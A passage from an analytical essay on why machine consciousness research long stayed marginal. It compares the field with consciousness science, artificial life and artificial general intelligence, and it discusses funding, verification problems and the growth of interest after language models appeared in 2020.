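The experiments were possible because people can say what they experienced. In a typical design, a researcher flashes a picture between two patterned images, which can hide it from conscious perception, and adjusts the display so that people see the picture on some trials and miss it on others. After each trial, people report whether they saw it. The researcher then compares their brain activity when they saw the picture with their brain activity when they missed it. The picture is the same each time, so any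 difference must come from something else, and conscious perception is an obvious candidate.

Some of the difference may instead come from remembering the picture or preparing to report it, and Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth say that researchers have increasingly tried to rule this out. Browning and Veit note that people can also misreport or invent their experiences. Still, the method provides a result that another laboratory can check, and it doesn't require a definition of consciousness.

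In the early twentieth century, behaviourist psychologists excluded such reports from science. *Opportunities and challenges for a maturing science of consciousness* (Michel, Beck and colleagues, 2019) credits the careful use of reports with opening up new areas of neuroscience.

The method does not transfer to machines because, as *The measurement of consciousness* acknowledges, computers can generate such reports too. A roboticist in 2005 could record everything that happened inside a simulated Khepera, far more than a brain scanner can record in a person. But the roboticist had no trustworthy report to compare with the recording.

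Brain imaging also helped. Seth and colleagues say the situation "changed dramatically" in the 1990s, when functional imaging let researchers watch a living brain while the person had different experiences. They also mention Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman, who turned to consciousness after winning Nobel prizes for other work. Hoel credits the laureates with making the subject acceptable again. A Nobel laureate could use the word "consciousness" without worrying about tenure, unlike an assistant professor such as Hod Lipson. Overgaard (2017), in *The Status and Future of Consciousness Research*, gives less weight to the technology and thinks scientists' and philosophers' new willingness to work on each other's questions mattered more. All three changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

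Machine consciousness research had some of this prestige and interdisciplinary openness, but not the reports. Crick's collaborator Christof Koch helped organise the Banbury workshop, and philosophers and engineers had worked together from the start.

### Patients as a reason to pay

Consciousness science also had a use that did not depend on settling its theoretical disputes. One measure, the perturbational complexity index, works in three steps:

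1. A magnetic coil sends a brief pulse into the patient's brain.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads.
3. A program measures how varied the response is, using a method related to file compression. A simple, repetitive response gets a low score and a varied one gets a high score.

Researchers have used the index to look for signs of consciousness in people left unresponsive by a severe brain injury. Integrated information theory inspired the index, but it does not measure that theory's Φ, and Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth say the results are also compatible with the global workspace theory. Doctors can therefore use it without choosing between the two theories. Researchers have also used brain imaging to communicate with patients whom doctors had believed to be in a vegetative state.

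A hospital that wants to know whether a patient is conscious needs a consciousness researcher, or someone using the same methods. The US Navy wanted to assign sailors to jobs, which an ordinary program might have done as well as IDA. This difference fits the explanation based on weak demonstrations, though the engineers were not entirely to blame for the weakness. Researchers testing the index could compare waking, sleeping and anaesthetised volunteers, but the engineers had no comparable set of robots.

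Consciousness science has also discarded some ideas. Researchers once thought that brain rhythms of about 40 cycles per second were uniquely connected with consciousness, but later evidence led most of them to abandon this idea. They have been slower to discard theories. According to figures that Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth cite, only 15 per cent of experiments challenged a theory, and 7 per cent tested more than one theory at once. Having human data did not make researchers eager to look for evidence against their own theories.

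### A small field by other standards

Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth call consciousness science "somewhat marginal" within neuroscience. At the 2023 meeting of the Society for Neuroscience, 92 abstracts included the word "consciousness", while 4,297 included "behavior" and 7,237 included "brain". Tens of thousands of people attend that meeting, but fewer than 500 usually attend the meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness.

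*An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (Michel, Fleming and colleagues, 2018), which Browning and Veit cite, gives more detail on funding and jobs. The researchers questioned 249 people and classed 43 per cent of them as experts. Thirty-six per cent of respondents thought funding was harder to get for consciousness research than for other parts of neuroscience, and about half said the same of academic jobs. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, so the results do not just reflect specialists' complaints about their own field. But the researchers recruited respondents through social media and asked about perceptions of funding, not actual applications.

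According to the 2019 statement by Michel and colleagues, 0.25 per cent of the European Research Council's grants between 2007 and 2017 went to projects on consciousness. The share at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was a tenth of that. The hard problem is just as hard in Europe as in the United States, so it cannot explain a tenfold difference. The difference is more striking because the NIH funds medical research, while the European council also funds physicists and historians.

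Ten of the twelve researchers who appear most often in machine consciousness programmes worked in Europe, as one would expect if European funders were more receptive. But that list relies heavily on a review by David Gamez, who works in Britain and may have known the European groups better. And nobody has shown that the council's willingness to fund research on human consciousness extended to robots.

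Anil Seth's €2.43 million grant came from the council's 2020 competition and was announced by the University of Sussex on 22 April 2021, so it is not evidence of European generosity before 2020. The competition gave €507 million to 209 researchers, an average of about €2.43 million each, and 8 per cent of applicants succeeded. Seth's award was therefore ordinary in size, but the scheme was very selective. It shows that a consciousness researcher could compete on equal terms by then, at least in Europe.

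*Aligning consciousness science and U.S. funding agency priorities* (Bradford, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a "vicious cycle" in which scarce funding makes the field look less legitimate, which presumably makes funding scarcer still. In 2022 the project behind the paper brought twenty early-career researchers together with officials from four American funding agencies, including the Office of Naval Research, which had paid for IDA. The resulting advice was largely about wording. Applicants should define their terms and use precise phrases such as "conscious perception" or "perceptual awareness", because reviewers may understand "consciousness" to mean anything from being awake to having feelings.

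This is some of the best evidence that a missing definition can cost a field money. The loss happens when a reviewer from another discipline reads a proposal and has to guess what it is about. An applicant can prevent much of this by defining the word for one project, even if the field never agrees on a general definition. A machine consciousness group could have done the same for a project on attention or imagination, but a definition would not have solved the problem if the group was proposing to create real experience.

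Consciousness science also had a publicity problem. In the survey, 44 per cent of respondents thought the popular media covered it less accurately than other scientific topics, and only 5 per cent thought it was covered more accurately. In 2019 Michel and colleagues still worried that journalists preferred grand theories to experimental details. The field grew anyway, so exaggerated coverage alone does not prevent growth.

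### Artificial life

Artificial life began as a named field at a workshop in Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1987. *Artificial life* (Gershenson and Čejková, 2021) describes the field's aim as studying life "as it could be". Its researchers write simulations, build robots, or make lifelike chemical systems in the laboratory.

Artificial life researchers have never agreed on what life is. *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) lists more than fifty definitions from 2001 or earlier. One from 1993 identifies life with the ability to communicate. NASA's working definition, from 1994, requires a self-sustained chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, which rules out every computer program. The biologist Antonio Lazcano said, "Life is like music; you can describe it but not define it." According to *Hybrid Life* (2022), finding a general definition is still the field's main goal.

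Christopher Langton, a founder of artificial life who organised its 1987 workshop, made claims at least as bold as anything Owen Holland said about CRONOS. He said that new technology would soon allow people to create new forms of life, and that this would confront humanity with its most far-reaching challenges so far.

Artificial life nonetheless lasted. A conference series that began with the workshop was still running in 2022, and all five annual meetings from 2018 included a special session on combining living, artificial and cognitive systems. Witkowski, Ikegami and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Artificial Life—Next Generation Perspectives*, after the 2018 conference in Tokyo, that many researchers valued the community as a source of creativity and a place for ideas that did not fit a mainstream field. Machine consciousness researchers had used it this way when they held their 2013 workshop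 in Taormina.

None of these sources counts artificial life's researchers or adds up its grants, so it is unclear how much bigger the field was than machine consciousness. It had little success with its hardest questions. In 2000 Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed fourteen open problems, and Gershenson and Čejková reported 21 years later that nobody had solved any of them. In *The past, present, and future of artificial life* (2014), Aguilar, Santamaría-Bonfil and colleagues wrote that the field seemed to be "losing its boundaries and merging with other fields". That could mean other fields had found its methods useful, or that there was less and less reason for a separate field.

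Artificial life had a vague goal, bold promises and a list of unsolved problems, yet it kept its own conference for more than three decades. This suggests that a vague goal and hype are not enough to explain why machine consciousness research stayed marginal. The comparison is much weaker evidence against the hard problem as an explanation, because artificial life has no equivalent problem, or no longer has one. Biologists once debated whether living things contained a vital force, but Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth note that biomedical science removed the need for one by explaining what living things do.

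Two researchers who disagree about whether a self-copying program is alive can still agree that it copies itself, count the copies and watch how they change. Once they have described everything the program does, it is hard to say what else they could discover about whether it is alive. But if they disagree about whether a robot feels pain, even a complete description of the robot may not resolve the disagreement. Most machine consciousness projects modelled things that others could also observe and count, such as prediction and attention. Their researchers could have worked as artificial life researchers did, and some did, but people outside the field kept asking whether the machines felt anything.

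### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, is another case of a vague aim surrounded by hype. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compiled the definitions of intelligence that Manzotti and Chella cited. Despite the disagreement among those definitions, Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with general intelligence as its aim. Researchers could test their systems at Go or conversation without agreeing on when a system would count as generally intelligent, and companies could sell useful products in the meantime. Neither had to show that a machine felt anything. The case is further evidence that a vague definition and extravagant promises don't necessarily keep a field marginal, but it differs from machine consciousness in so many other respects, especially money, that it supports few other conclusions.

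### What changed after 2020

The number of publications on machine consciousness grew faster after 2020, and its journal resumed. Several other things changed at about the same time.

Language models could now hold a conversation, and many people began to wonder whether they were conscious. Elamrani cites surveys in which many respondents believed that current AI systems might already have some form of consciousness, and a majority expected sentient machines within a hundred years. Hoel calls language models a "forcing function" for a subject that he says had been "a little weird and niche". In his example, a student falls in love with a chatbot because science cannot tell him that it is lying when it says it loves him. If a chatbot did have feelings, he thinks it would deserve legal protection. Both possibilities gave people with no interest in building a conscious machine a reason to want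 to know whether chatbots were conscious.

Well-known AI researchers also took part, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who gave a keynote lecture at the ASSC's 2023 meeting in New York. That August, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and seventeen colleagues, including Bengio, published the report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They worked out what several scientific theories of consciousness would require of a computer system and listed fourteen "indicator properties", such as a global workspace with limited capacity. A system with more of these properties is a stronger candidate for consciousness. They concluded that no existing system was a strong candidate, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators.

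Gamez had done something similar with one simulated network in 2008, but the three theories he used gave conflicting predictions. Butlin, Long and colleagues covered more theories and combined their requirements into a list that readers could use even if they were unsure which theory was right. They also assessed systems that millions of people had heard of.

By 2026 researchers were also looking for workspace-like structure in language models. Stan Franklin had designed IDA with a workspace, so finding one there would have proved nothing. A workspace that developed during training, without anyone designing it, would suggest that such a structure helps with the task. In Gamez's terms, it would be a result about architecture (MC3). Whether the model felt anything would still depend on whether global workspace theory is true and applies to computers.

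New funding is harder to document. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a private funder, has paid for rival theorists to design experiments together. Five of these collaborations had started by 2023, but they test theories on people and animals. American science agencies supported a meeting on consciousness research in June 2023, according to *Next frontiers in consciousness research*, and the workshops that Bradford and colleagues describe led to eight small research awards worth about $150,000 in total. None of this money was for building conscious machines, although better-tested theories would help anyone who tried. This evidence is therefore not enough to credit new grants with the increase in publications after 2020.

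### What stayed the same

Researchers still have no agreed theory and no test that works on machines. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth describe such a test as a key future development. *Illuminating consciousness*, a review from May 2026, sets out four rival views of how experience relates to the physical world, including the view that everything is physical and the view that mind is more fundamental than matter. Hoel thinks that the problem of defining consciousness is "pretty much solved" and that researchers understand the remaining difficulties much better than they did. Even if he is right about human consciousness, researchers still can't tell which machines are conscious.

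When Butlin, Long and colleagues proposed their fourteen indicators of consciousness, they adopted the working hypothesis that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth say that this remains debated, and that consciousness may require something biological. If it does, a computer could have all fourteen indicators without being conscious.

Verification may even have become harder. A language model learns from text in which people describe their experiences, so it can describe experiences fluently whether or not it has any. In 2005 an engineer had to program a robot to say that it was in pain, but a model can now learn to say so without anyone intending it.

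Interest therefore grew while the hard problem and the verification problem remained, so these problems do not always keep people away. For someone worried about chatbots, the lack of a test is a reason to start working on the subject.

Language models also bear on the explanation based on weak demonstrations. The field's researchers had hoped to impress people with a machine built on a theory of consciousness, but the machines that did impress people came from ordinary machine learning. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth believe there is nothing it is like to be GPT-5, and they expect AI and consciousness to keep diverging. Language models did bring attention to the subject, as we would expect if the explanation were right. But engineers had produced fluent conversation, one of Gamez's examples of conscious behaviour (MC1), without designing for consciousness, which makes it harder to argue that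 a robot needs consciousness to perform well.

Builders also face a new objection. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth argue that researchers should not deliberately try to create artificial consciousness, partly because someone might then copy a suffering machine in vast numbers. This position is consistent with Seth's earlier defence of models that are not themselves conscious. A project like CRONOS would now have to answer people who fear that it might be conscious, as well as those who doubt, as critics of CRONOS did, that it ever could be.

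### Did the old field revive?

Judging by the names, most of the newcomers came from outside machine consciousness research. None of the twelve people who recur in the earlier programmes is among the nineteen who wrote the 2023 report. Four of the nineteen (Stephen Fleming, Chris Frith, Matthias Michel and Megan Peters) had signed the 2019 statement on consciousness science by Michel and colleagues. Bengio spoke at the consciousness science conference, not at one for machine consciousness.

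Aleksander, Franklin and Holland built their own systems and hoped to show that some mechanism of consciousness would work in them. Butlin, Long and colleagues assessed systems that other people had built for other purposes, so, unlike the CRONOS team, they did not have to build a robot first.

The older work continued. Some of the journal's original authors wrote for it again in 2020, and the designs Elamrani reviews often use theories that the field was discussing before 2015. The journal's relaunch came more than two years before ChatGPT, so it cannot have been a response to public excitement about chatbots. Elamrani's figures combine everything since 2020 into a single total, so they do not show how much of the growth came before ChatGPT.

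The old field seems to have recovered modestly while a newer and better-known one, using some of the same theories, grew alongside it. Growth after 2020 is therefore limited evidence about why the old field stayed marginal before then. If most of that growth came from philosophers and neuroscientists assessing chatbots, it does not show that Holland or Haikonen would have prospered in 2005 with a different grant or a better test.

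### The explanations against the cases

The table shows whether each of the six handicaps was also present in the comparison cases.

| Handicap | Consciousness science | Artificial life | Artificial general intelligence | Machine consciousness after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed definition or test | No definition; usable measures in humans | No definition; behaviour is observable | No definition; tests of particular abilities | Still present |
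| Hard problem and unverifiable results | Hard problem present; human reports help with verification | Largely absent | Absent | Still present |
| Weak demonstrations | Less of a problem, because of clinical uses | Mixed: lifelike systems, but main problems unsolved | Present at first, then much reduced | Reduced, mainly by machines from outside the field |
| Little money | Present, especially in the US | Not established | Absent once companies invested | Eased for human research; not established for machines |
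| Small, scattered community | Small, but with regular meetings since 1997 | Size not established; long-running conference | Absent in recent years | Eased by newcomers |
| Hype | Present | Present | Present | Present |

Hype is the easiest explanation to judge because every comparison case had it and still grew or lasted. The lack of a definition is almost as weak an explanation, although researchers in the three other fields had something they could measure without one. Consciousness science faced the hard problem in full, but researchers could work around it by using subjects' reports. The problem also remained in full for machine consciousness after 2020, when many people decided that the question was urgent anyway. The two older comparison fields also held regular meetings from early on, which may have helped them grow or may only show that enough people were interested to keep coming.

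The table can't support much more than this. Six handicaps, each present or absent, can occur in 64 combinations, and there are only four cases. None of them involved a change in only one handicap. Capable language models, public concern and new researchers all arrived within a few years of each other, so any of them could have caused the growth after 2020.

The choice of cases is also biased, because all of them survived. A fair test would include fields that had the same handicaps and disappeared, but these are harder to find because they leave fewer reviews and conference websites. The cases are not independent either, since Baars, Dehaene and Seth all contributed to both consciousness science and machine consciousness, and a good idea or a bad reputation could easily have passed from one field to the other.

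A narrower comparison avoids some of these problems. Within consciousness science, some people study *states* of consciousness, such as sleep, anaesthesia and coma, while others study its *contents*, such as whether someone sees a face. Both groups use the suspect word "consciousness" and face the same hard problem. Yet Michel and colleagues say that research on states had won several major NIH grants in recent years, while research on contents had found American public funding relatively hard to get. Hoel likewise counted twelve NIH grants for states and five for contents. The obvious difference is that anaesthetists and neurologists need to know about states. But seventeen grants are very few, and we don't know how many people applied for each kind, so we can't be sure that the NIH preferred one to the other.
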